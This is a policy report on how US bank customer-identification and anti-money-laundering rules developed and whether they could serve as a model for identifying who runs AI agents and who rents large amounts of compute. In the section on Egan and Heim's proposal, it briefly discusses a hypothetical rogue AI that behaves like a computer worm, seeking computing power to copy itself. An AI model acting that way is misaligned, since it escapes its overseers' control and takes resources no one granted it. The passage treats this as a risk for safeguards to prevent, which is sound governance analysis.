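# Bank customer-identification rules as a model for identifying who runs AI agents

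## How banks came to identify their customers, 1970 to 2018

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out actions with little supervision, such as making purchases, phoning restaurants or filing government forms. The people it deals with often cannot tell who runs it. An agent may have both a deployer, the organisation that runs it and serves it to users, and a principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. If a travel company offers a booking agent, the company is the deployer and the traveller who asks for a flight is the principal. People who run an agent for themselves have no separate deployer. A shop cannot sue software, so if an agent places a fraudulent order, the shop needs to reach one of these parties.

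People looking for a precedent often turn to banking. Banks also deal with customers who act at a distance and through intermediaries, usually companies, and the law makes banks responsible for finding out who those customers are. Know your customer (KYC) rules require a business to verify who its customer is and judge the risk the customer poses. They are part of the wider anti-money-laundering (AML) rules on records, monitoring and reporting. Researchers at or linked to the Centre for the Governance of AI have drawn on these rules in proposals for computing power and AI agents. The rules developed piecemeal. American banks had to report large cash transactions from the 1970s, but they had no general duty to verify who was opening an account until 2003, or to ask who owned a corporate customer until 2018.

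### Cash reports and the Bank of Boston

Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) in October 1970. Despite its name, the Act limits secrecy by letting the Treasury require financial institutions to keep records and file reports that help criminal, tax and regulatory investigations. The best known is a report on cash transactions above $10,000 in one business day. That threshold has not risen with inflation, so the requirement now covers far more ordinary transactions than it once did. In 1970, $10,000 had the buying power of about $83,000 in 2025.

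Banks and civil liberties groups challenged the Bank Secrecy Act. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld the Act's record-keeping and domestic reporting rules, and in *United States v. Miller* (1976), it held that customers have no Fourth Amendment protection for records their bank holds about them. The government could therefore require banks to collect information and could then obtain it from them without a search warrant, though Congress added some statutory protection in 1978.

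For years the authorities seldom enforced the reporting duty, so it had little effect. That changed in February 1985, when the Bank of Boston pleaded guilty to a felony for failing to report $1.2 billion in cash transactions with nine foreign banks and paid a record fine of $500,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Capitol Hill Probers Still Zero in on Bank of Boston*. The bank, which blamed a "systems failure", had missed a requirement dating from 1980 even though some ten to twelve of its departments handled the overseas transactions, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Bank integrity*. Federal investigators found the transactions while looking into a Boston family with alleged links to organised crime, not by noticing that reports were missing, according to the same newspaper's *Boston bank says it misread law that led to record-setting fine*.

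The fine was about four cents for every hundred dollars the bank had failed to report, which seems too small to have deterred banks on its own. The guilty plea and the publicity probably did more. Other large banks soon announced that they too had not fully complied with the reporting rules, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Bank of Boston reassures shareholders*, and the Bank of Boston found another 1,200 unreported international transactions, worth $110 million. In August the Treasury fined Crocker National Bank in San Francisco $2.25 million for failing to report $3.98 billion in cash, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US turns closer scrutiny on banks in money laundering*. Bank of America's $4.75 million penalty followed in January 1986, as the Los Angeles Times' *B of A Fined $4.75 Million for Not Reporting Cash Dealings* reported.

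Banks responded to the Boston case by filing far more cash reports. The Internal Revenue Service received 68,218 in January 1985, the month before the case broke, and more than 270,000 a month about a year later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Banks quadrupled their reports of cash transfers* (1986). Some of the increase may have come from nervous banks filing reports that the law did not require, but a fourfold rise in a year is hard to explain unless many banks had not been filing required reports.

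Customers can get around a fixed threshold by splitting their deposits to stay below it, a practice called structuring. In 1992 Congress provided for the suspicious activity report, which depends more on the bank's judgement. It is a confidential report to the authorities about a transaction that may involve crime, and the bank is not allowed to tell the customer that it has filed one.

### An international standard without a treaty

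Strict banks in one country do less good if the same money can enter through a lenient neighbour. The G7 governments set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) at their 1989 summit in Paris to write common standards. It published its first forty recommendations in 1990 and now has 40 members, according to the Austrian Finance Ministry's *Financial Action Task Force*. The current recommendations date from 2012 (FATF 2012) and have been revised many times, most recently in June 2026.

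The Recommendations first require each country to assess how criminals could launder money through its economy and to put more effort where the risk is greater. In February 2025 FATF revised this part so that countries must also allow and encourage simpler checks where the risk is low. Banks may not keep anonymous accounts, and they must carry out customer due diligence (CDD), which means identifying the customer and verifying the identity, finding the beneficial owner (the human being who ultimately owns or controls a company), learning the purpose of the relationship, and monitoring the account afterwards. They must keep the records for at least five years. If they suspect that funds come from crime, they must promptly tell the national financial intelligence unit. In the United States that is the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that writes and enforces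 rules under the BSA.

The Recommendations also require governments to ensure that their authorities can obtain accurate, current information on who owns and controls companies. A bank that asks a company who owns it has little to check the answer against if the state has never collected that information. FATF tightened this requirement in March 2022 and added definitions for nominee shareholders and directors, who hold shares or a board seat on someone else's instructions.

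No treaty binds countries to FATF's standards, so FATF relies on inspection and publicity. In a mutual evaluation, assessors drawn largely from other countries examine a country's laws and how well they work, and FATF publishes the result. The current round gives more weight to results than earlier rounds did. FATF adopted its first two reports, on Belgium and Malaysia, in October 2025 (FATF, 2025). After an evaluation, the country receives a list of recommended actions with deadlines (FATF, 2026).

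FATF can put countries with serious gaps on one of two public lists. Those on the "grey list" have agreed to fix particular deficiencies by set dates while FATF monitors them more closely (FATF 2026). The "black list" names countries whose failings FATF considers so dangerous that it calls on other states to protect the financial system from them. Burkina Faso, Mozambique, Nigeria and South Africa left the grey list in October 2025 after completing their action plans.

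The body that keeps the grey list cannot fine anyone, but listing a country reduces the capital flowing into it. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, found that the fall was large and statistically significant. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, a paper from the Inter-American Development Bank, puts the fall in banking and capital inflows at 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP. The effect is hard to estimate because the weaknesses that put a country on the list may deter investors anyway, and because firms that expect a listing adjust early, so the drop on the day of the announcement understates the full response. The second paper combines two statistical methods to deal with these problems, and inflows fall under both.

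### The proposal of 1998

In December 1998 four American bank regulators proposed nearly identical rules under the name "Know Your Customer". The rules would have required banks to determine who their customers were, where their money came from and what transactions were normal for them. Banks would also have had to monitor accounts for unusual transactions and report any that looked suspicious. The regulators presented this as guidance on how to meet duties that banks already had under the Bank Secrecy Act (BSA).

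Most people who commented on the proposal opposed it. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many state-chartered banks, received 254,394 comments, of which 105 were in favour, according to its *Minimum Security Devices and Procedures and Bank Secrecy Act Compliance* (1999). Most came from private citizens who considered it an invasion of their privacy. The Federal Reserve (1999) received over 17,000 comments on its own version. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, received over 16,000, according to its withdrawal notice (1999), and almost all of them opposed the proposal.

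Banks also objected. They expected high costs, especially for small banks, and feared losing customers to financial firms the rule did not cover. Some argued that they already knew their customers, and others did not want to divert staff from preparing their computers for the year 2000. Individual commenters doubted that the programme would stop money laundering at all. By the end of March 1999 all four regulators had withdrawn their proposals.

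Most of the substance of the 1998 plan was adopted later. Verifying identity became a general duty in 2003, and a 2016 rule required banks to build a picture of each customer's expected activity and compare it with what the customer then did. Only the duty to establish where every customer's money came from was never adopted as a general requirement. Yet the proposal that led to the 2003 rule drew only about 500 comments, most of them from the industry. It appeared less than a year after the attacks of September 2001, Congress had ordered it, and it covered only identity, whereas the 1998 plan had also spelled out how banks would monitor ordinary people's transactions. We cannot tell from the comment counts which of these differences mattered most.

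### Verifying who opens an account

In section 326 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which President Bush signed on 26 October 2001, Congress required financial institutions to verify the identity of anyone seeking to open an account, keep records of how they did it, and check the person against government lists of known or suspected terrorists. Treasury and the bank regulators turned this into a detailed rule, FinCEN's *Customer Identification Programs for Banks, Savings Associations, Credit Unions* (2003), and gave banks until 1 October 2003 to comply. The rule requires every bank to have a written customer identification program (CIP) suited to its size and business.

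The Code of Federal Regulations' *Customer identification program requirements for banks* contains the version now in force. Before opening an account, the bank must generally obtain four items:

- the customer's name;
- a date of birth, if the customer is an individual;
- an address, which for a company means a place of business or other physical location;
- an identification number, which for Americans is a taxpayer number and for foreigners may be the number of a passport or similar document.

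A bank can verify a customer's identity within a reasonable time after opening the account. Banks that use documents typically ask individuals for an unexpired government identity card with a photograph, such as a driving licence or passport. For companies, they may accept certified articles of incorporation, a business licence or a partnership agreement. A bank can also verify identity without documents by contacting the customer, comparing the customer's details with a credit bureau or public database, checking references with other banks or obtaining a financial statement. Its procedures must cover people who have no photo identification and people who open an account without visiting a branch.

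The law requires these methods to give the bank only a "reasonable belief" that it knows the customer's true identity, and the bank decides how much checking that takes based on the risks. Banks disagreed about this flexibility when Treasury proposed the rule. Some wanted no fixed minimum so that they could concentrate on the riskiest accounts, while some smaller banks asked for precise instructions because they worried about how examiners would interpret a vague duty.

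Banks must also plan for cases in which they cannot verify a customer's identity. The written program should describe when to refuse an account, on what terms a customer may use one while checks continue, when to close it after those checks have failed, and when to file a suspicious activity report. An unverified customer can therefore use an account for a while, within limits the bank sets. The bank may also wait a reasonable time after opening an account before checking the customer against terrorist lists, unless another rule or directive requires the check sooner.

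A bank keeps the four identifying items for five years after the account closes or, for credit cards, after it closes or goes dormant. It keeps its description of the documents, the results of other checks and the resolution of any discrepancy for five years after making the record. The bank will therefore still have the name and address of a customer who joined twenty years ago, but may have discarded the evidence that supported them. A bank may also rely on another bank's checks if the reliance is reasonable and the other bank is regulated, has its own AML duties and is contracted to certify its compliance every year.

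The procedure applies only when there is an account, so it does not cover someone who cashes a cheque, wires money or buys a money order without a formal banking relationship. It also concerns only identity, and FinCEN and the bank regulators warned in joint guidance that a CIP alone would not satisfy a bank's other duties, such as reporting suspicious activity.

### Finding the people behind a company

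The 2003 rule left a large gap for corporate customers. A company could prove its existence with its articles of incorporation, and the bank had to look at the people with authority over the account only if it could not otherwise verify the company. Criminals used shell companies to exploit this gap. FinCEN's *Customer Due Diligence Requirements for Financial Institutions* (2016) acknowledged that institutions had no general duty to know who owned or controlled the companies they served. The new rule, known as the CDD rule, required them to start identifying these people by 11 May 2018.

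The rule explicitly requires a bank to understand the nature and purpose of each customer relationship well enough to form a risk profile, a baseline for judging later activity. Suspicious activity reporting had already implied this duty. The profile may be as simple as the type of customer and the type of account, and it need not include a score. If a small local business suddenly starts wiring money abroad for no apparent reason, the profile helps the bank notice. The bank must then reassess the risk and update its customer information, including the owners' names if those may have changed. It does not have to update its files on a fixed schedule. FinCEN described the ownership information as a "snapshot", taken when the account opens and revised when normal monitoring gives the bank a reason.

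The new duty was to identify a company's beneficial owners, whom *Beneficial ownership requirements for legal entity customers*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, defines by two tests. Under the ownership test, the bank must identify every individual who directly or indirectly holds 25 percent or more of the company. Under the control test, it must identify one individual with significant responsibility for running the company, such as the chief executive or a general partner. At most four people can hold 25 percent each, so a company has between one and five beneficial owners under the rule. Listed companies, banks and many other regulated firms are exempt, and for most non-profit corporations only the control test applies. If a trust holds 25 percent or more, the bank records the trustee.

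A person's indirect holdings in a customer are added together. In an example from FinCEN's *CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs* (2026), Betty owns 20 percent of a customer through one company and 16⅔ percent through another. The bank must identify her because her total is 36⅔ percent, although neither holding alone would be large enough to require it.

The ownership test works poorly when ownership is spread out. Suppose four people each own 24 percent of a company and a fifth owns the remaining 4 percent. Nobody reaches 25 percent, so the bank identifies no owners under this test. It records one person under the control test, perhaps a hired manager with no shares, and the four people who together own 96 percent of the company do not appear in its files as owners. When FinCEN issued the rule, it gave a similar example of five siblings who each owned 20 percent of a firm. The bank would identify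 only the eldest, because he ran the firm.

Some commenters had asked for a threshold of 10 percent, which would have covered all four of the large owners in the first example. FinCEN refused because a bank might then have had to identify as many as eleven people for one customer, and because 25 percent matched both the FATF standard and the practice of many other countries. It also rejected a fallback under which a company would always name at least one person with a significant stake, because working out who held the largest share seemed impractical. FinCEN relied instead on the control test, which guarantees that the bank has at least one person's name on file even when no owner reaches 25 percent.

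The reliability of the owner's name depends on the customer's honesty. The person opening the account, who need not be an owner, provides the information and certifies it to the best of their knowledge. The bank then verifies the identities of the people named, for which a photocopied driving licence can be enough. It does not have to verify that they own the company, and may rely on the customer's answer unless it knows of facts that cast reasonable doubt on it. Banks that commented on the rule argued that such information would be of limited use. Law enforcement agencies disagreed, saying that the name of a real person with some link to the company gives investigators somewhere to start, and that a false declaration can help prosecutors prove intent.

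Their argument is persuasive for an investigation that has already begun, but less so for prevention, since owners who know the threshold can divide their shares to stay under it without lying. FinCEN also considered that possibility. An employee who suspects such an arrangement may have to file a suspicious activity report, but the bank has no duty to look for such arrangements.

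## Evasion, cost and lost access to banking, up to 2026

### Structuring

Owners who divide their shares to stay below 25 percent are using a method that people with cash had long used to stay under the $10,000 reporting threshold. If someone deposits $45,000 in cash all at once, the bank files a report. If they deposit $9,000 on each of five days, no day's total exceeds $10,000 and the bank files no cash report. Making all five deposits on one day at different branches of the same bank should not work, because a bank must add up the day's deposits if it knows they come from the same person. But if the customer uses five banks, each receives only $9,000.

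At first it was unclear whether structuring was a crime. The Bank Secrecy Act put the duty to report on the bank, and some appeals courts overturned the convictions of customers who had merely kept their transactions small. In October 1986, Congress made structuring a federal offence through the Money Laundering Control Act. Some AI papers wrongly attribute this change to the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001. The offence carries up to five years in prison, and prosecutors do not have to show that the money came from crime.

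Prosecutors once had to show that the customer knew structuring was illegal. Waldemar Ratzlaf tried to pay $100,000 of a $160,000 casino debt in cash. When the casino told him it would have to report the payment, he went from bank to bank buying cashier's cheques for less than $10,000 each. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court reversed his conviction because the jury had not been told that it had to find he knew he was breaking the law. Congress removed that requirement the same year.

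As a result, the law against structuring easily catches people who have done nothing else wrong. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, which audits the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), examined 278 structuring investigations in a 2017 report and found that 91 percent involved legally earned money. In 2019 Congress barred the IRS from seizing money for structuring unless the money came from an illegal source or the owner was hiding some other crime. A bank cannot tell from a string of $9,000 deposits alone whether the customer is a drug dealer or a shopkeeper who dislikes paperwork.

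### Buying a company without showing a passport

A criminal can keep their name out of a bank's files by opening an account in a company's name. Countries can meet FATF's standards on company ownership by requiring the firms that set up companies to check their customers' identities. *Global Shell Games* (2012), by the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman, reports a test of whether these firms did so. The researchers posed as consultants who wanted to set up a company confidentially and sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 firms in 182 countries.

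The researchers varied the emails at random. Some came from an apparently low-risk customer, while others suggested corruption or terrorist financing. Some mentioned the international rules or the penalties for breaking them, and in others the sender offered to pay extra to avoid the paperwork.

In 48 percent of their replies, the firms did not ask for proper identification, such as a certified copy of a passport, and in 22 percent they asked for no identity documents at all. Mentioning the rules made firms no more likely to follow them, even when the email also mentioned penalties. Offering extra money made them much less likely to ask for certified documents. Firms in tax havens complied more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain, which had spent years pressing the havens to be stricter.

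These percentages count only the firms that replied. A firm that recognised a suspicious request may have deleted it, and fewer firms replied to the apparent terrorist financiers. The researchers stopped before buying anything, so some firms might have asked for documents later. The American result should be read differently, because American law did not require these firms to identify a company's owners. Even so, the experiment is better evidence than a country's own account of its laws, because the firms thought they were dealing with real customers.

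### TD Bank

Identifying customers does little good if the bank then ignores what they do. In October 2024 TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money and to failing to maintain an adequate AML programme. It agreed to pay about $3 billion in total, and the OCC capped the size of its American retail banking business.

According to the Justice Department's announcement, TD's automated monitoring system left out all domestic electronic transfers between banks, most cheques and several other kinds of transaction. As a result, the bank failed to monitor 92 percent of its transaction volume, or about $18.3 trillion, between January 2018 and April 2024. Managers kept the compliance budget roughly flat while the bank grew. Three money-laundering networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts between 2019 and 2023.

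One network put more than $470 million, mostly in large cash deposits, into accounts held in other people's names. Its operators gave branch employees more than $57,000 in gift cards. The bank had a name for every account, and the branch staff knew the man who brought in the cash, but the bank left him out of more than 500 of the cash reports it filed on his deposits. Some employees openly discussed the likelihood that he was laundering money. Stricter identity checks when the accounts were opened might have exposed some of the front men, but the bank did not act on information that was already enough to stop the scheme.

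### The ownership register and its reversal

American states generally do not record beneficial owners when they register companies. Congress tried to fix this with the Corporate Transparency Act, which became law on 1 January 2021 and required companies to report their owners to a central register at FinCEN. The Act was meant to combat money laundering, tax fraud and other crime conducted through anonymous shell companies, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies*. Sanneh (2026) reported in *Beneficial ownership regime's demise removes tool for banks* that banks had hoped to use the register in their own customer checks.

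Reporting began on 1 January 2024 and lasted little more than a year for American companies. District courts in Texas blocked the requirement nationwide, and it did not come back into force until 18 February 2025. Less than two weeks later, the Treasury announced that it would not enforce the penalties against American citizens or companies. An interim rule in March 2025 exempted them from reporting.

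Opponents of the register objected mostly to its cost. The West Virginia Attorney General's *Attorney General McCuskey leads multistate coalition to protect small businesses* cites a FinCEN estimate of nearly $30 billion in compliance costs over the first two years, spread across about 32.6 million businesses. That is about $900 each, which is small for most firms but a lot for a one-person company. Supporters replied that criminals favour small, unremarkable companies like these.

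FinCEN made the exemption permanent in a final rule that took effect on 14 August 2026. Only foreign companies registered to do business in the United States must still report, and they need to name only their foreign owners. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Corporate Transparency* (2026) that the exemption covers more than 99 percent of the entities that previously had to report. The GAO recommended that the Treasury work out how to deal with the resulting gap in ownership information, but the Treasury disagreed.

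FinCEN also plans to delete the ownership information Americans have already reported. According to U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026), the deletion covers anyone FinCEN reasonably believes to be American, for instance because they reported a US passport. FinCEN cited privacy and information security as its reasons. Domestic companies had filed about 15 million reports before the exemption (Pycraft, *FATF US evaluation 2026*, 2026). FinCEN needs the National Archives' approval to dispose of the records, and the public comment period on that request closed on 30 November 2026.

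On 27 October the attorneys general of 20 states and the District of Columbia sued to overturn the exemption and stop the deletion, according to the law firm Sidley's summary, *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*. They argue that FinCEN cannot exempt nearly everyone Congress meant to cover, and that deleting the data would break federal record-keeping law. If they win only after FinCEN has deleted it, companies would have to file again.

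The reversal also affected the country's standing with FATF. In 2024 FATF had raised its rating of American rules on company ownership from non-compliant to largely compliant, according to its *United States' progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering* (2024). Its full evaluation of 1 December 2026 lowered the rating to partially compliant and judged the rules' effectiveness in practice "Low", the same as in 2016. Pycraft reports that the assessors compared an estimated 11,667 foreign companies a year with the 32 million companies the register was originally meant to cover. FATF gave the United States three years to complete a set of actions, including removing the exemption for American owners. It did not put the country on the grey list, and it rated most other parts of the American system highly.

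### Fewer checks at the bank

FinCEN defends the exemption partly on the grounds that banks must still identify the owners of their corporate customers. According to *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for Small Businesses*, a guide by the accounting firm Cherry Bekaert, FinCEN said these checks reduce the risk. They do for companies with an American bank account, but the register would have let banks compare what those customers said about their owners with a second source.

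FinCEN has also reduced how often banks must ask. The 2016 rule required them to identify and verify a company's owners every time it opened a new account. Under an order of 13 February 2026, FinCEN requires this in only three circumstances:

- when the company first opens an account with the bank;
- when the bank learns facts that reasonably call the earlier information into question;
- when the bank's own risk-based procedures require it.

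A company that opens a current account, a savings account and a loan account at one bank may now go through one check instead of three. This saves ordinary businesses a lot of repetition, but it also gives the bank fewer chances to discover that a company has changed hands, so the bank depends more on its monitoring. On 17 November 2026 FinCEN proposed writing the change into the regulations, according to Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements* (2026). The proposal would also specify what banks must collect about each owner and state explicitly that they may ask for more. Comments close on 19 January 2027.

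In April 2026 FinCEN (2026) proposed a wider reform of AML programmes, which would judge banks by how well their programmes combat crime and give less weight to technical compliance. Regulators would generally reserve enforcement for "significant or systemic" failures. The Federal Reserve proposed matching rules in July, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026), but FinCEN had not issued a final rule by early December. The consultancy K2 Integrity explains that the new requirements will take effect twelve months after the final rule if FinCEN adopts the proposal unchanged.

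### What compliance costs

The most careful cost figures come from GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), which studied only eleven banks and credit unions. It estimated that each spent between about $14,000 and $21 million on complying with the Bank Secrecy Act in 2018. The burden was heavier for small institutions, with compliance taking about 2 percent of operating expenses at each of the three smallest and less than 1 percent at each of the three largest. Size was not the only factor, since one large credit union spent 4.9 percent, according to Banking Exchange's *The Cost of AML Compliance for US Banks*. On average, verifying customers' identities accounted for 29 percent of compliance costs, and reporting suspicious and other activity for 28 percent.

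Industry surveys report much higher costs. LexisNexis Risk Solutions put the annual cost of financial crime compliance at $61 billion in the United States and Canada (*Study Reveals Annual Cost of Financial Crime Compliance Totals $61 Billion*, 2024) and, in an earlier survey of 1,181 compliance professionals, at more than $206 billion worldwide (2023). The company sells compliance products. When it released the $61 billion figure, one of its executives urged institutions to adopt better data and AI-based compliance models, according to InvestmentNews' *Financial crime compliance costs reach $61B for financial institutions*.

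Reaching the survey's $61 billion would take about 2,900 institutions each spending $21 million, the most that any bank in GAO's sample spent. The survey could still be right, because the biggest banks may spend far more than that and "financial crime compliance" covers more than the Bank Secrecy Act. GAO's eleven banks were not a representative sample, so their costs can't be scaled up to a reliable national total. But GAO's figures are the better guide to what a particular bank might pay.

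### How much criminal money the rules stop

If seizures are the measure, bank customer-identification rules stop very little money laundering. In a 2011 report, the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that criminals laundered about $1.6 trillion in 2009, or 2.7 percent of world output. It estimated that authorities seized or froze probably around 0.2 percent of the money laundered through the financial system.

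In *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020), Ronald Pol estimated that anti-money-laundering policy affects less than 0.1 percent of criminal finances and that complying with it costs more than a hundred times what authorities recover. Both estimates depend on the total amount of criminal money, which nobody can observe directly, and the cost ratio also depends on uncertain compliance costs. Still, the estimated total would have to be too high by a factor of ten or more for seizures to look substantial.

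Defenders of the rules reply that seizures are the wrong measure, because a fraudster who decides against opening an account leaves nothing to seize, and a bank record can help convict someone whose money is gone. There is good evidence that investigators use Bank Secrecy Act reports. GAO surveyed staff at six federal law enforcement agencies, and more than 72 percent said they had used the reports between 2015 and 2018. They most often found them useful for identifying new suspects or expanding an investigation. Agencies searched FinCEN's database in about 133,000 cases in 2018, 31 percent more than in 2014.

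This evidence doesn't show how many of those cases would have failed without the reports, and the evidence on deterrence is even weaker. The rules seem much better at helping investigators follow people they already suspect than at keeping criminal money out of banks. It is hard to say whether that justifies the burden the rules impose, particularly because some of it falls on people who lose their accounts.

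### Who loses accounts

De-risking is when banks close or refuse accounts for whole groups of customers instead of managing the risk of each. The Treasury's *De-Risking Strategy* (2023) identified three groups that suffer most: small and medium-sized money transmitters, which many immigrants use to send money home; charities working in dangerous places; and foreign banks that send relatively few payments through American ones. Relatives waiting for remittances or civilians waiting for aid may ultimately lose out.

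The Treasury found that profit was the main reason. Suppose a money transmitter brings a bank $5,000 a year in fees, but monitoring its payments properly costs $8,000. The bank loses money even if the customer is honest. If the customer is a criminal, the bank may also face a large fine, whereas it usually faces no penalty for turning away an honest customer. Closing the account therefore makes sense for the bank, even when keeping it open would be better for the public.

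Survey evidence fits this explanation. In a GAO survey, 40 of the 86 responding banks with money transmitter customers had closed at least one money transmitter's account between 2014 and 2016 for reasons related to money laundering. Common reasons were that customers had not supplied the information the bank needed and that compliance costs had made them unprofitable. In another GAO survey, an estimated 80 percent of banks near the US southwest border (margin of error 11 percentage points) had closed accounts because of money-laundering risk, according to regreport.info (2018). Some of those closures were surely justified, so the figure does not measure wrongful exclusion.

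Customers often cannot find out why a bank closed their account. Suspicious activity reports are confidential, and banks generally do not have to explain a closure. A customer who lost an account because of a mistake may therefore not know what to correct.

FATF has tried to make banks less cautious about low-risk customers. In February 2025 it revised its standards, telling countries to encourage simpler checks on these customers and telling supervisors to take account of the steps banks already take to reduce risk. It also replaced the word "commensurate" with "proportionate". In June 2025 it updated its guidance on financial inclusion. Simpler checks could make some small accounts worth keeping. They will do less for money transmitters and charities in conflict zones, which banks tend to classify as high-risk, and a bank that refuses these customers still has little to fear from its regulator.

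## Proposals to carry the rules over to cloud computing and AI agents, 2023 to 2025

The most detailed proposal to apply bank KYC to AI covers the rental of computers, not agents. Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, and most developers rent them from a compute provider, usually a cloud company. In 2023 American cloud companies did not have to find out who their customers were. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government require them to. Heim worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, as did Alan Chan, the lead author of three later papers on agents, which mention KYC only in passing.

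### KYC for compute providers

The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips over the internet. Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on such rentals. A compute provider can see how much each customer uses and cut them off at any time, whereas an exporter cannot recall a chip it has shipped. Egan and Heim wanted providers to identify their largest customers so that the government could restrict particular ones.

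Banks check everyone who opens an account, but under this proposal compute providers would check only customers who use a very large amount of computing power, measured as a total number of arithmetic operations. Providers already bill by the chip-hour, so they can estimate the total without looking at a customer's data. For example, 1,000 chips that each perform up to 10¹⁵ operations a second can perform at most about 2.6 × 10²⁴ in thirty days. Egan and Heim suggested an initial threshold of roughly the amount used to train GPT-4, at an estimated cost of $50 million. Only a handful of models had used that much at the time. Providers would get a warning when a customer reached, for example, 50 or 80 percent of the threshold, and would cut off anyone who reached the threshold without completing the checks.

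A fixed compute threshold would become outdated, as the banks' $10,000 threshold has. It could become too broad as typical training runs grow, or too lax as better training methods let developers build equally dangerous models with fewer operations. Egan and Heim therefore wanted the government to review the threshold regularly.

Most of the identity checks come from banking. The provider would collect a company's name, proof of incorporation, registered address and tax number, and the names of its directors and senior managers. It would also identify every beneficial owner, record their nationality and home address, and check the answers against government registries. Egan and Heim took their definition of a beneficial owner from FinCEN's company register. It covers anyone who owns at least 25 percent of the company and everyone who exercises substantial control, whereas a bank needs to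 name only one person with such control. Four investors with 24 percent each could still go unrecorded if none of them exercised substantial control.

Egan and Heim expected the register to help expose shell companies. FinCEN has since exempted American companies from it, so a compute provider would now have much less information to check those companies' answers against. Egan and Heim also suggested that government investigators carry out spot checks, which would be practical because few customers would be large enough to need checking.

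The reporting duty differs more from the banks' version. Bank employees must judge whether a transaction looks suspicious. Here the government would draw up "high-risk" profiles, and providers would report the customers who matched them. Possible warning signs include:

- an entry on an American sanctions or export-control list;
- owners or board members with strong ties to a country of concern;
- unclear sources of funding;
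- a request for far more computing power than developers normally use for leading models.

Providers would also keep records of whom they supplied and whom they refused.

Compute providers would have less information than a bank, which can see the amount, date and recipient of a payment. A provider knows which chips a customer is using, for how long and how they are connected, but usually not what the customer is computing. Some providers sell services designed to prevent them from seeing this. Customers would have to state their purpose, but the provider could check it only roughly, for instance by noticing a pattern of use typical of training when the customer had claimed to be running a finished model. Egan and Heim accepted this limit, partly because they expected the industry to resist anything more intrusive.

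### Penalties and splitting

Egan and Heim concluded from the Bank of Boston case that companies may ignore a reporting duty until regulators punish someone. They called for substantial penalties for deliberate violations, suggested rewards for whistleblowers, and wanted the government to be able to order a provider to cut off a customer. Their conclusion is reasonable, although something other than the fine itself probably changed the banks' behaviour.

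They also expected customers to imitate structuring by dividing a large project into pieces below the threshold. Each provider would have to detect a single customer posing as several. To catch a customer who used several providers, the providers would have to share information, which American antitrust law may restrict. A cryptographic technique called private set intersection could let two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest.

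Splitting a large transaction into small ones is harder with computing than with cash. Five deposits of $9,000 are worth as much as one of $45,000, but chips training a model together need fast connections to one another, so developers prefer one large cluster. Orders worth tens of millions of dollars also usually go through a sales team. These obstacles are much weaker for agents, since someone can run many of them on separate small machines.

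Egan and Heim expected their scheme to cost little because it would affect only a small number of customers at a few very large companies. For comparison, they cited an estimate that financial-crime compliance cost American institutions $40.7 billion in 2022. They worried more that customers would move to countries with looser rules, and proposed an international body modelled on FATF to align standards.

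Egan and Heim's proposal covers the development of AI models but not their large-scale deployment. They discuss agents in a footnote about a hypothetical AI system that behaves like a computer worm and tries to obtain more computing power, perhaps to copy itself. They wrote that checks should ensure that whoever obtains computing power is a legitimate legal entity, so that a rogue AI cannot obtain it. But the high threshold would defeat this purpose, because running a few copies of such a system would take far less computing power than training GPT-4 did, so the provider would never check it. Stopping it would require at least light checks on small customers too. Egan and Heim suggested such a lower tier, which they hoped to build on an order that President Trump had signed in 2021.

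### The Commerce Department's unfinished rule

The order of 19 January 2021 directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers. It was meant to combat cyberattacks, not to control AI. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers American export controls, published the proposed rules in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024).

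The proposal would have required cloud companies to run a customer identification program (CIP), the name banks use for their own procedure. It also covered the training of large AI models that could be used in cyberattacks. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Who I(aa)S Your Foreign Customer?* (2024), the proposal implemented part of President Biden's October 2023 order on AI as well as the 2021 order. Egan and Heim had wanted thorough checks on a few very large customers, American or foreign, whereas Commerce proposed identity checks on foreign customers of any size.

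A company cannot reliably tell which customers are foreign without checking all of them. i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, objected that its members would probably have to collect and keep information on every American customer too. The objection is strong because a foreign hacker has an obvious reason to claim to be American. The think tank ITIF, in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), supported the goal but expected the rule to be ineffective, create new privacy risks and make American cloud companies less competitive.

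Commerce appears never to have finished the rule. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as proposed but not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, and there was no sign of a final version or a formal withdrawal by early December 2026. Commerce may still be able to finish the identity checks, because the president has extended the national emergency over cyberattacks until April 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026). The part on AI training has weaker support, because the government has repealed the October 2023 order, as the law firm Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* notes.

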